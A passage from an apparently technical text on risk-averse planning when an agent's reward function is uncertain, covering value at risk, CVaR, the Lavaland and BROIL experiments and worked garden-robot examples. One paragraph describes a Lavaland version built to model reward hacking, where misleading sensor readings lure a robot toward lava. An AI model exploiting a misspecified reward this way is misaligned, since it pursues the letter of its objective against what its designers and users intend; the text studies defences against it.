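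Another option is to rescale the returns directly, so that the best route gets 1 and the worst gets 0 under every function. In the garden, trampling the plants under function 1 loses 45 compared with the detour. After rescaling, that loss counts for no more than the 9 lost by taking the detour under functions 3 to 10. The worst-case rule then picks the verge, whose lowest return is one third, against 0 for both other routes. CVaR at q = 0.5 picks the shortcut, at 0.6 against 0.33 for the verge. Rescaling this way discards the information that one possible mistake is much more serious than the others, which was the robot's reason to be careful.

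The agent can keep that information if it has a common unit of comparison. If it is reasonable to assume that a minute of the owner's time is worth the same under every candidate reward function, the agent can rescale each function so that a minute is worth 1. Candidate A's penalty for a trampled plant then stays 54 times as large as candidate B's, whether the designer works in minutes or hours. The assumption may be wrong, but the designer can discuss it with the owner more easily than they could discuss the norm of a weight vector.

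### One worst case for the plan or one for each step

Rewards arrive step by step, so a cautious agent also has to decide whether to look for the worst case before or after adding them up. Consider a plan with two steps. Under one reward function it earns 10 and then −10, and under another it earns −10 and then 10. Its total is 0 under both, so the worst case for the plan as a whole is 0. If the agent takes the lower score at each step and then adds, it gets −10 twice, a total of −20. In symbols, the two rules are

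whole plan: minᵢ Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ), and step by step: Σₜ minᵢ rᵢ(sₜ).

The stepwise total is never higher than the whole-plan figure, and the two are equal only if one reward function gives the lowest score at every step. Similarly, for CVaR, the tail averages of the separate steps never add up to more than the tail average of the total.

For an agent that trusts its posterior, the whole plan is the more accurate unit of comparison, because neither candidate in the example gives a total of −20. The stepwise rule is much easier to compute, however, because taking the lowest score at each state produces another reward function, which any ordinary planning algorithm can use. The whole-plan minimum doesn't split into a separate score for each state, so the problem is no longer a standard Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an earlier linear programming method that can handle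 it.

Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues use a larger unit still, the expected return of a whole policy under one reward function. When the policy involves chance, its worst case can differ from that of a single plan. Suppose one plan earns 10 under the first reward function and −10 under the second, and another plan earns the reverse. An agent that tosses a coin between them has an expected return of 0 under both functions, so its policy has a worst case of 0, but each plan it might carry out has a worst case of −10. The coin toss counts as a safeguard only if the owner cares about the average over many crossings rather than about each one.

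### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested risk-averse planning in Lavaland, a grid of cells on which a robot moves in four directions. Each cell is dirt, grass, a target or, in the test maps only, lava. The true reward favours reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The designer writes a reward for a training map with 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then plans on a test map with 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The maps are random, but the generator tends to group similar terrain into patches and keeps the share of lava in the test maps close to 5%.

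The experiment has four versions. In the simplest, the robot has one feature for each type of terrain, including lava. Another version models reward hacking, where a robot collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Two sensors give matching readings for every cell on the training map, but on the test map one gives the reading for grass when it detects lava and the other gives the reading for a target.

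The other two versions are harder because the robot gets no terrain labels. For each cell, it receives 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the type of terrain. In one version, the designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 sampled observations of familiar terrain, with a score of 1 for targets, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, she trains a classifier to recognize the three familiar types and attaches the same scores to its outputs.

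Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried both units with all three reference points, using the first two versions. The unit made the largest difference, and the stepwise minimum did much better. They suspected that the limited number of posterior samples was the reason, and a rough calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose there are 50 samples and three types of terrain, and each sample has an independent 10% chance of giving a bad score to each type. The chance that every type gets a bad score from at least one sample is 98%, but the chance that at least one sample gives a bad score to all three types is only 5%.

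If this explanation is right, the stepwise rule did well because its excessive pessimism made up for a sparse sample, and an agent with a better sample would need that pessimism less.

The training feature counts were the best reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. With only 5% lava, the robot can usually find a path much like the ones it would have taken in training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation. On a map of mostly unfamiliar terrain, there might be no such path, and trying to match the training feature counts would give the robot little guidance.

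The main experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. It compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that planned cautiously over samples from the inverse reward design posterior, using each of the two approximations to the posterior's normalizer. The cautious robots avoided lava in the simplest version and were less often drawn to the deceptive cells in the reward-hacking version. The pattern was essentially the same in the two versions that used raw observations instead of labels, even though neither the designer nor the robot had a feature that stood for lava.

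All the robots did worse with the classifier. It had to assign every lava cell to one of the three familiar types, so there was a fair chance that it would misclassify at least one lava cell as a target, which would draw the literal robot there. The cautious robots did worse because the classifier's outputs were poorly matched to a linear reward.

These results are weaker evidence for caution than they appear. The outcome measure counts only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score, and the rates don't measure how much longer the cautious robots took to reach a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner using the same two versions that make up half of the main experiment, so the raw-observation result is more convincing. The literal robot lacked both the posterior and the cautious rule, so the experiment can't separate their effects.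 Including a robot that maximized the mean over the same posterior would have made that possible. Hadfield-Menell argued in the interview that such a robot would behave much like the literal one, because it would value unfamiliar terrain at its prior average and might well drive through it.

The concession about the pot of gold follows from the same design. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell said that, as far as the robot can tell, the new terrain might be a magic carpet that would take it straight to the gold. Suppose each posterior sample is equally likely to give a new terrain a reward above or below the reference point. With ten samples, the chance that all of them put it above is 1 in 1,024, so the stepwise minimum is almost certain to be negative whether the terrain is lava or gold. The robot can't tell the two apart under any choice of zero point, scale or unit, and Hadfield-Menell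 and colleagues expect it will have to use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

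## Maximizing a percentile of the return

Once returns under different reward functions are comparable, the agent can work out what return each policy is nearly certain to reach, and choose the policy for which that figure is highest. This is the percentile criterion. In symbols, the agent chooses a policy and a number y together:

maximize y, subject to P(return(policy, r) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − q,

where the probability is taken over the posterior for r. The condition is called a chance constraint because it only has to hold with a stated probability. The largest y that a given policy allows is its value at risk.

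At q = 0.05, the constraint means that, given the evidence, the true reward function has at least a 95% probability of giving the policy a return of y or more. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes y as a guarantee at that level of confidence. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the posterior and applies to the return averaged over chance events, so a robot with a guaranteed return of 5 can still get less on a crossing where it skids.

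### When the rewards are normally distributed

A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the expected visit counts u(s, a) as the weights. If the posterior over rewards is a joint normal distribution, every policy's return is normally distributed too, and its percentiles depend only on its mean and standard deviation. Delage and Mannor used this fact to show that, when the transition probabilities are known, the agent can find the best policy by solving

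maximize u · r̄ − z √(uᵀ K u)

over all the visit counts that some policy can produce. The first term is the mean return, with r̄ as the mean reward function. K is the covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each reward is and how the errors in different rewards go together, so √(uᵀ K u) is the standard deviation of the return. The multiplier z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the chosen percentile. It is 1.28 at q = 0.1, 1.64 at q = 0.05 and 0 at q = 0.5, where the criterion becomes the mean.

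The visit counts can't be negative, and for every state s′ they have to satisfy

Σ_a u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ u(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, γ is the discount factor and the last sum runs over all states and actions. In words, visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. The agent then recovers the policy by taking action a in state s with probability u(s, a) / Σ_b u(s, b).

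This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. It is not convex when q is above 0.5, because z is then negative and the objective increases with uncertainty.

The covariance matrix lets the agent spread its risk. Suppose one policy earns all its reward in one region, where the reward has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. At q = 0.05 its guaranteed return is 10 − 1.64 × 4, or 3.4. A second policy divides its time equally among four regions, each with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4. If the four errors are independent, the standard deviation of its return is 2 and its guaranteed return is 5.7. If the errors are perfectly correlated, its guaranteed return is 2.4, so the agent prefers the first policy.

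Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, point out that the result extends, with only a change of multiplier, to elliptically symmetric distributions, some of which have much fatter tails than the normal. They replace z with √((1 − q)/q), which is 4.36 at q = 0.05, if the agent trusts only the mean and the covariance.

The garden posterior is far from normal, and treating it as normal changes the robot's behaviour. The returns of the shortcut, the verge and the detour have means of 7.4, 6.9 and 5 and standard deviations of 16.2, 2.3 and 0. With these figures, the formula selects the detour for q below about 0.20, the verge from there to about 0.49, and the shortcut at 0.5. At q = 0.3 it puts the shortcut's guaranteed return at −1.1, but the exact figure is 14, because the shortcut returns 14 with probability 0.8. The formula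 makes the robot more careful here only because the −40 inflates the standard deviation. At q = 0.05 the formula overstates the shortcut's guaranteed return, giving −19 when the exact figure is −40.

### Why the general case is hard

For general distributions of rewards, Delage and Mannor proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Part of the difficulty is that a mixture of two good policies can be worse than either. Suppose that plan A returns −10 under reward function 1 and 10 under the other nine, while plan B returns −10 under function 2 and 10 under the other nine. At q = 0.1 the criterion is the second-worst return, which is 10 for both plans. An agent that tosses a coin between them has an expected return of 0 under functions 1 and 2, so its second-worst return is 0. A search that improves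 a policy by small steps can therefore get stuck at plan A, even if there is a better policy that it could reach only by passing through these mixtures. The example also shows that the criterion violates one of the coherence axioms, which are conditions that financial mathematicians expect a sensible measure of risk to meet.

With a finite sample of reward functions, the hard part is deciding which ones to ignore. Once those are chosen, applying the worst-case rule to the rest is a linear program, because returns are linear in the visit counts. Ten functions with q = 0.2 give only 45 pairs to try, but 2,000 samples with q = 0.05 give about 10¹⁷¹ possible sets of 100.

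A mixed-integer program gives each reward function a yes-or-no variable for whether to ignore it. This avoids checking every set, but the running time can still grow very quickly. Steimle (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, reports that exact methods had so far worked only on small processes for related problems in which the candidate models can also differ in their transitions.

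### Bounding the loss of a policy the agent already has

Calculating the value at risk of a given policy is much easier than finding the best policy. The agent evaluates the policy under each sampled reward function, sorts the results and takes the one at the chosen percentile. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum used this method to estimate the loss of a policy that a robot has learned from demonstrations, meaning how far its return might fall short of the best attainable return. Since doubling a reward function doubles the loss, they scaled each candidate's feature weights so that their absolute values add up to 1.

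A percentile read from a sample is only an estimate, so Brown and Niekum moved further up the sorted list to allow for sampling error. With N samples, the position of the loss they report is

k = N(1 − q) + z′ √(N q(1 − q)) − ½, rounded up,

where z′ = 1.64 gives 95% confidence in the estimate. For 2,000 samples and q = 0.05, the bound is the 1,916th smallest loss instead of the 1,900th. For ten samples the formula asks for the 11th smallest, which doesn't exist. A ten-member ensemble therefore can't support a bound of this kind at all. The formula also assumes independent samples, which the steps of a Markov chain are not.

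Brown and Niekum tested the method in 200 random grid worlds, using policies learned by an earlier algorithm. At q = 0.05 the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. An older theoretical bound for the same algorithm was 143 after one demonstration, although no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. That bound would have fallen to 0.94 only after 23,146 demonstrations.

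These demonstrations were perfect. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the bounds stayed accurate if the assumed reliability β was above 1 and no higher than 10. At β = 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss because the method treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices.

A driving simulation shows what the posterior adds to a worst-case bound. Brown and Niekum gave the agent one 100-step demonstration of collision-free driving and asked it to rank three policies. The worst-case method, used for comparison, assumes the reward function that most heavily penalizes the difference between a policy's feature totals and the demonstrator's.

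| Policy | Average collisions | Value-at-risk bound on loss, q = 0.05 | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the right lane more than the demonstrator did, and lane use changes the feature totals more than collisions do. The worst-case bound doesn't account for how unlikely it is that a demonstrator who avoided every car cares mainly about lanes.

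A robot whose bound is too high can ask for more demonstrations before it acts. Delage and Mannor's earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, also combined the percentile criterion with a strategy for using money, time or computation to reduce uncertainty. The robot can also try to improve its policy. Brown and Niekum changed the action in one state at a time, kept the change that most reduced the value at risk of the loss, and stopped when no single change helped. In a small grid, the resulting policy avoided a type of cell that the demonstration had shown to be undesirable, though not how undesirable. This search can miss the best policy because two changes may help together when neither helps alone.

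### Losses beyond the percentile

For the garden robot, the percentile criterion amounts to ranking the routes by their worst, second-worst or third-worst return.

| Tail fraction q | Return that counts | Shortcut | Verge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Worst | −40 | 1 | 5 | Detour |
| From 0.1 to just under 0.2 | Second-worst | 2 | 4 | 5 | Detour |
| 0.2 | Third-worst | 14 | 8 | 5 | Shortcut |

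Higher values of q give the same result as 0.2, because the eight best returns of each route are equal. At q = 0.2 the −40 doesn't affect the choice, and neither would −40,000. Brown and colleagues give this as a reason to reject value at risk where rare outcomes can be catastrophic.

The robot never takes the verge, although the verge's mean return is only half a point lower than the shortcut's and its lowest return is 1 instead of −40. Increasing q from 0.19 to 0.2 moves the robot from the most cautious route to the least cautious one. A designer who wanted a compromise could not get one by adjusting q.

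Optimization makes the problem worse, because a search over many policies tends to find ones that do badly under the reward functions the criterion ignores. Suppose a fourth route returns 6 under nine of the reward functions and −1,000 under function 1. At q = 0.1 it beats the detour, since its second-worst return is 6. By choosing it, the robot accepts a one-in-ten probability of a return of −1,000 in exchange for one extra point.

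Measuring loss instead of return, as Brown and Niekum did, doesn't fix this. The shortcut's losses are 45 under function 1, 3 under function 2 and 0 under the rest. At q = 0.1 the criterion depends on the second-largest loss, which is 3 for the shortcut, 6 for the verge and 9 for the detour. The robot therefore tramples the plants, whereas applying the criterion to plain returns at the same q would have kept it on the paving.

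These problems don't arise when returns are normally distributed, because the mean and standard deviation then determine the whole tail, so a policy can't have a hidden disaster beyond the percentile. CVaR is then also the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and at q = 0.1 it selects the same policy as value at risk at about q = 0.04. Assuming normality thus makes the percentile criterion easy to optimize and removes its main defect, but a posterior with a small probability of disaster violates that assumption.

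### The case for value at risk with few samples

Ignoring the far tail has an advantage when the agent has to estimate that tail from data. For this reason, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) prefer value at risk to CVaR in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, and use it in a model that also guards against errors in the reward distribution. They acknowledge that value at risk doesn't reflect extreme outcomes beyond the percentile.

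Ruan and colleagues' supporting experiment has one state and two actions. The reward for the first action follows a Student t distribution, a bell shape whose tails become fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. They used 4, 3 and 2 degrees of freedom. The reward for the second action has the same distribution moved up by a constant, so the second action is always better. The constant was 5% to 25% of the size of the first action's true value at risk at q = 0.1, or of its true CVaR when they tested CVaR. The decision maker saw 1,000 random rewards for each action, estimated the measure being tested for both actions, and chose the action with the higher estimate. They recorded how often the decision maker chose the second action over 10,000 tests. Both measures led to the correct choice more often as the constant grew, and value at risk was increasingly more accurate than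 CVaR as the tails became fatter.

A rough calculation shows why. At q = 0.1, the estimate of CVaR averages the worst 100 of the 1,000 rewards. With 2 degrees of freedom, the worst reward is typically around −22, which by itself lowers the average by about 0.22. The smallest constant in the CVaR test was 0.21, so one unlucky draw can hide the difference between the two actions. In about one batch in ten, the worst reward is below −69. The estimate of value at risk uses only the reward at the edge of the tail, so it is the same whether the worst reward is −22 or −69.

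The experiment can't show which measure handles catastrophes better, because the second action is better at every percentile and on average. Both measures correctly rank it higher, so the experiment only tests which ranking can be estimated more reliably. In the garden, the two measures give different answers. At q = 0.3, value at risk is easy to estimate for the shortcut, since almost any large sample gives the correct figure of 14, but that figure doesn't reflect how bad a disaster would be, which the robot needs to know. The only evidence of this in the sample comes from the extreme draws, which also make CVaR unstable.

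Even CVaR doesn't account for a disaster that is absent from the sample. A disaster with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent draws.

The advantage of value at risk may also be smaller for an uncertain reward function than for the data that Ruan and colleagues considered. Their decision maker has a fixed number of past observations, whereas an agent with a posterior can draw more reward functions as long as it has computing time. Discounted returns are bounded if the features are bounded and the agent limits the size of their weights, as Brown and Niekum did. Student t distributions are unbounded, and with 2 degrees of freedom their variance is infinite. An ensemble of ten reward models is closer to the experiment, because each extra sample requires training another model, but ten samples are too few to estimate either measure well.

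## Optimizing conditional value at risk in small problems

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the whole tail, so a disaster beyond the percentile lowers the score of any policy that risks it. CVaR is also much easier to optimize than the percentile. If the agent has a finite sample of reward functions and a Markov decision process small enough to write out state by state, it can use a linear program to find the policy with the best CVaR.

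### Averaging the tail of a finite list

For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. That definition can fail for a finite list of candidates, because it counts the full probability of the return at the edge of the tail even when only part of it belongs in the tail. At q = 0.3, the shortcut's value at risk is 14, its highest return, so the definition averages all its returns and gives the mean, 7.4. The verge likewise gets its mean, 6.9, so the robot takes the shortcut over the plants at a tail fraction that should have made it cautious.

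Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, include only enough of the probability at the tail's edge to bring the tail's total to q. At q = 0.3, the shortcut's tail then consists of function 1, function 2 and one eighth of the probability at 14, and its average is (−40 + 2 + 14)/3 = −8. The verge averages 4.3 and the detour 5, so the robot takes the detour. The edge can also fall within a single candidate's probability, as at q = 0.15, where the tail contains function 1 and half of function 2.

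| Tail fraction q | Shortcut | Verge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40 | 1 | 5 | Detour |
| 0.2 | −19 | 2.5 | 5 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5 | Verge |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 5 | Shortcut |

For q ≥ 0.2, the tail average is 14 − 6.6/q for the shortcut, 8 − 1.1/q for the verge and 5 for the detour. The detour therefore has the highest tail average below about q = 0.37, the verge from there to about 0.92, and the shortcut above that.

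The percentile criterion never chose the verge. CVaR changes more smoothly than a percentile as the tail fraction q varies. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR (their "expected shortfall") is continuous in q (their alpha) for any distribution with a finite average loss, even if the distribution has jumps. Two routes therefore have equal scores at the value of q where the choice switches between them, so a designer who sets q slightly too high or too low near that point loses little in tail average.

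### The auxiliary variable

Sorting a policy's returns and averaging the lowest ones is enough to score a single policy. It is awkward inside an optimization, because the order of the returns changes with the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoid the sorting with a formula that contains one extra variable, σ:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ · max(0, σ − returnᵢ)].

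Here σ is a threshold return, and the sum is the average amount by which the policy's return falls short of it. Raising σ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall under every candidate whose return is below σ, which subtracts the same amount times P(return < σ)/q. The bracket therefore grows while the probability below σ is less than q, and shrinks once that probability exceeds q. The best σ is the value at risk, the return at the edge of the tail.

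For the verge at q = 0.5, a threshold σ of 4 gives 4 − 2 × 0.3 = 3.4, a threshold of 8 gives 8 − 2 × 1.1 = 5.8, and a threshold of 10 gives 10 − 2 × 3.1 = 3.8. The maximum is 5.8, as in the table. Several thresholds can tie for the maximum. At q = 0.2, every σ from 4 to 8 gives the verge's tail average of 2.5, so a solver may return a σ that differs from the value at risk even when the CVaR is correct.

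### Coherence and the choice among policies

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of financial risk, and called measures that meet all four coherent. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) argues that the risk measures robots use should meet them too. It also notes that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk. The conditions are usually stated for losses, but are easy to restate for a score that an agent gives to a policy's returns.

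Monotonicity requires that if policy A returns at least as much as policy B under every candidate reward function, A must score at least as high as B. Penalizing variance can violate this condition. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four equally likely disturbances, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is better under the first disturbance and equal under the rest. But its mean cost plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the worse controller because its costs are less spread out.

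Translation invariance means that adding the same constant to a policy's return under every candidate reward function raises its score by that constant. A guaranteed bonus therefore doesn't change how cautious the agent is. The condition doesn't cover arbitrary constants that differ between candidates, so the agent still has to remove those by choosing a reference point.

If a risk measure is positively homogeneous, multiplying all of a policy's returns by a positive number multiplies its score by the same number. Converting every candidate reward function from minutes to hours therefore does not change the choice among policies. The entropic risk measure lacks this property, so its temperature has to be in units of reward.

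The remaining condition is subadditivity, which for returns means that if the agent adds up the returns of two policies under each candidate, the score of the total is at least the sum of the two separate scores. Majumdar and Pavone picture two robots, each of which can make up for a failure of the other. For an agent choosing one policy, the main consequence concerns mixtures. If the agent follows A with probability w and B otherwise, its expected return under each candidate is w times A's plus (1 − w) times B's. Subadditivity and homogeneity together give

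score(mixture) ≥ w · score(A) + (1 − w) · score(B),

so a mixture never scores below the weighted average of its parts.

Value at risk meets every condition except subadditivity. Acerbi and Tasche show the failure with two risky bonds that never default together. Suppose each loses 100 with probability 0.04, and q = 0.05. Each bond alone has a value at risk of 0, but the pair loses 100 with probability 0.08, so its value at risk is 100. The uncorrected tail average also fails, giving a loss of 4 for each bond and 100 for the pair. The figure for each bond is only 4 because the threshold is 0 and every outcome is at or below it, so the average includes all outcomes. CVaR gives 80 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than their sum of 160 and so consistent with subadditivity.

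Majumdar and Pavone add two conditions to the four. Policies with the same distribution of returns should get the same score, and combining policies whose returns rise and fall together should bring no benefit. They cite a theorem that a measure satisfies all six conditions exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail fractions. The blend of mean and CVaR that Brown, Niekum and Petrik use is one such average, since the mean is CVaR at q = 1.

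None of these conditions makes an agent's decisions consistent over time. Suppose there are six equally likely candidate reward functions, and the agent can either wait, for a return of 0, or carry out a plan. The plan returns −20, 22 and 22 under candidates 1 to 3, and 1 under each of the others. At q = 2/3, the tail covers four candidates and the plan's tail average is −4.25, so the agent waits. If it first learned whether the true reward function was among candidates 1 to 3 or 4 to 6, the tail would cover two of the remaining three, and the plan's tail average would be 1 in either case. The agent would therefore carry out the plan whichever group it learned, even though it rejects the plan beforehand. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure step by step to avoid such reversals, but concede that the resulting score is harder to interpret.

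### Why randomized policies help

Suppose the owner has two flower beds and cares about only one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. A route across the bed she doesn't care about returns 10, and a route across the other returns 0. The robot has two equally likely candidate reward functions, one for each bed she might care about. The two routes return (10, 0) and (0, 10) under these functions, so each has a worst case of 0. If the robot tosses a coin to choose a route, its expected return is 5 under both functions, so its worst-case expected return is 5.

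CVaR gives the same figures at every q up to 0.5. At q = 1, both routes and the coin toss score 5. An agent that maximizes the mean never needs to randomize, because a mixture's mean return is the weighted average of its parts' mean returns and can't exceed the highest of them.

Randomizing raises the tail average only when policies do badly under different candidates. It doesn't help in the original garden, where the shortcut and the verge both have their lowest return under function 1, their next lowest under function 2 and their highest under the rest, while the detour's return never changes. Since these returns never move in opposite directions, the tail average of any mixture is the weighted average of the routes' tail averages, and no mixture beats the best single route. The switching points therefore stay at 0.37 and 0.92 even if the robot can randomize.

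As with the earlier coin toss between two plans, this helps only if the owner cares about the average over many crossings.

### The linear program

Brown and colleagues' *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL) finds the policy that maximizes a blend of mean and CVaR over a finite sample of reward functions, given known transition probabilities.

As in the percentile program, the optimization is over the visit counts u(s, a) (state-action occupancies), subject to the same flow constraints. Any non-negative counts that satisfy them correspond to a policy, possibly randomized, whose return under candidate rᵢ is u · rᵢ.

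For a fixed policy, CVaR is a maximum over σ. The agent also wants to maximize over policies, and it can do both at once by treating u and σ as variables in a single problem. It doesn't have to know in advance which candidates will be in the tail.

The expression max(0, σ − u · rᵢ) has a kink, so it isn't linear. The program replaces it with a variable zᵢ for the shortfall under each candidate, constrained to be at least 0 and at least σ − u · rᵢ. Increasing zᵢ lowers the objective, so the solver makes each zᵢ as small as the constraints permit, which is max(0, σ − u · rᵢ).

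With the blending weight λ on the mean, the complete program is

maximize λ Σᵢ pᵢ (u · rᵢ) + (1 − λ) [σ − (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ]

subject to

zᵢ ≥ σ − u · rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every candidate i,

the flow constraints on u for every state,

u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The agent then turns the visit counts into action probabilities as in the percentile program. If the policy never reaches a state, the counts for that state are all zero and don't determine any probabilities, so the designer has to supply a default action.

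In the garden at q = 0.1, the blended objective is highest for the detour when λ is below about 0.68, for the verge from there to about 0.99, and for the shortcut above that. A small positive λ is useful even to a very cautious designer, because pure CVaR does not depend on returns outside the tail. For example, a route that returned 5 under function 1 and 6 under the other nine would never be worse than the detour and would usually be better, but the two would tie at q = 0.1 and λ = 0. Any positive λ would break the tie in favour of the new route.

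To maximize baseline regret instead of plain return, the agent subtracts the demonstrator's estimated return under each candidate from u · rᵢ. These estimates don't depend on the policy, so the agent can drop them from the mean term, but they must stay in the shortfall constraints because they differ between candidates and affect which ones fall in the tail.

The standard-form programs in the paper's appendix wrongly have a plus in front of the shortfall term inside the CVaR bracket, where the main text correctly has a minus. With a plus, a solver could raise the objective without limit by making the shortfalls larger.

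With N sampled reward functions, the program has one variable for each state-action pair, one for each sample, and σ. Its size grows linearly with N, whereas the exact percentile problem requires choosing among an enormous number of subsets. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop with a standard solver. They compare this with an earlier CVaR method that took two hours on a grid of similar size, but that method solves a different problem, in which the reward function is known and the risk comes from chance in the environment. The two minutes also exclude the time spent sampling the posterior.

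### Replacing machine parts

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory with many ageing machines. The model has four states, for successive stages of wear, and two actions, replacing parts or doing nothing. A machine is equally likely to start in any state, and the discount factor is 0.95. The cost of replacement is drawn from a normal distribution, and the cost of doing nothing from a gamma distribution with a low mean but a long tail of high costs that gets longer as the machine ages.

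With no demonstrations, the uncertainty came from a prior. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from it, set alpha to 0.99 (q = 0.01) and solved the program for different values of λ. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaces anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ falls, the policy starts to replace parts with some probability. At λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that.

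Intermediate probabilities make sense for this problem because doing nothing and replacing parts have separate uncertain costs, so dividing the visits between them spreads the risk, as the coin toss did with the flower beds. A factory with many machines can implement a 40% replacement probability by replacing parts in 40% of them. The cost it actually pays is then close to the average over the policy's random choices.

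Brown and colleagues plotted mean return against CVaR for the whole range of λ. The curve is the efficient frontier, where neither quantity can be raised without lowering the other. A small loss in mean return brought a large improvement in CVaR, and the return distributions for λ below 1 had much shorter tails than the one for the mean alone. At q = 0.01, each tail average depends on only 20 samples. Brown and colleagues don't mention evaluating the policies on new draws from the prior, so the frontier may somewhat overstate CVaR.

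### A demonstration that leaves the route open

The other experiment uses a small grid of red and white cells with unknown costs and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent sees one demonstration, which heads for the exit over white cells. The demonstration suggests that red is worse than white, but not by how much, and it doesn't visit the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, rescaled each to unit norm, and set alpha to 0.95 (q = 0.05).

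With baseline regret as the measure, the policy for λ = 0 avoids red cells completely. As λ rises, the policy cuts through red cells more readily, and at λ = 1 it takes the short route out. With plain returns, even the policy for λ = 0 crosses a red cell at the far right.

A simplified case shows how the most cautious policy for plain returns can take the shortcut. Suppose a short path crosses two white cells and one red, a long path crosses five white cells, and the demonstrator crossed four. Under candidate A, white cells have a reward of 0 and red cells a reward of −1. Under candidate B, both have a reward of about −0.7. Ignoring discounting, the returns are as follows.

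| | Return under A | Return under B | Lowest return | Lowest baseline regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | −1 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1 |
| Long path | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −0.7 |
| Demonstrator | 0 | −2.8 | | |

With plain returns, B is the bad case for both paths because every step carries a large penalty, so the agent takes the short path. With baseline regret, the demonstrator's own large penalty under B offsets most of the long path's penalty. The largest shortfall is now the short path's under A, where the agent enters a red cell and the demonstrator did not, so the agent takes the long path.

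Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two earlier methods. LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning) is a worst-case method that guards against the reward function under which the agent does worst relative to the demonstrator, regardless of how well that function fits the demonstration. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is risk-neutral and matches the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping the agent's actions as random as possible. LPAL avoided red cells, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals exactly, which made its policy so random that it was sometimes slow to leave. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit.

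Brown and colleagues scored each policy under every posterior sample and sorted the results, so that they could compare the policies "without committing to a particular ground-truth reward function". Both versions of BROIL did much better than the two earlier methods. On the frontier for baseline regret, BROIL beat them on mean and CVaR.

Some of this advantage follows from the design of the test. For each λ, the program finds the highest blend of mean and CVaR that any policy can reach on its samples. Brown and colleagues describe only one set of 2,000 samples for this grid. If they also tested the policies on that set, no other method could produce a policy beyond BROIL's frontier, and the experiment could only measure how far the other methods fall short.

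The size of the gap is also hard to attribute to the treatment of risk. Both competing methods produce policies that wander, which lowers their return under nearly every candidate reward function. LPAL also had only one demonstration to learn from, a disadvantage because, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, it needs very accurate estimates of the demonstrator's feature totals. A worst-case planner that used the same 2,000 samples would have been a closer comparison. The most informative contrast is between BROIL's policies at different values of λ, since they differ only in how much weight they give to the tail.

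Scoring over the posterior also can't detect errors in the posterior itself. If the assumed reliability of the demonstrator is too high or too low, the error affects both the policy and its score. To find such errors, a researcher could choose a true reward function, use it to generate demonstrations from a demonstrator who doesn't quite fit the model, and score every policy under that reward function. Over many repetitions, the worst results would show whether maximizing CVaR over the posterior had protected the agent from bad outcomes under the true reward.

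## Optimizing conditional value at risk in large problems

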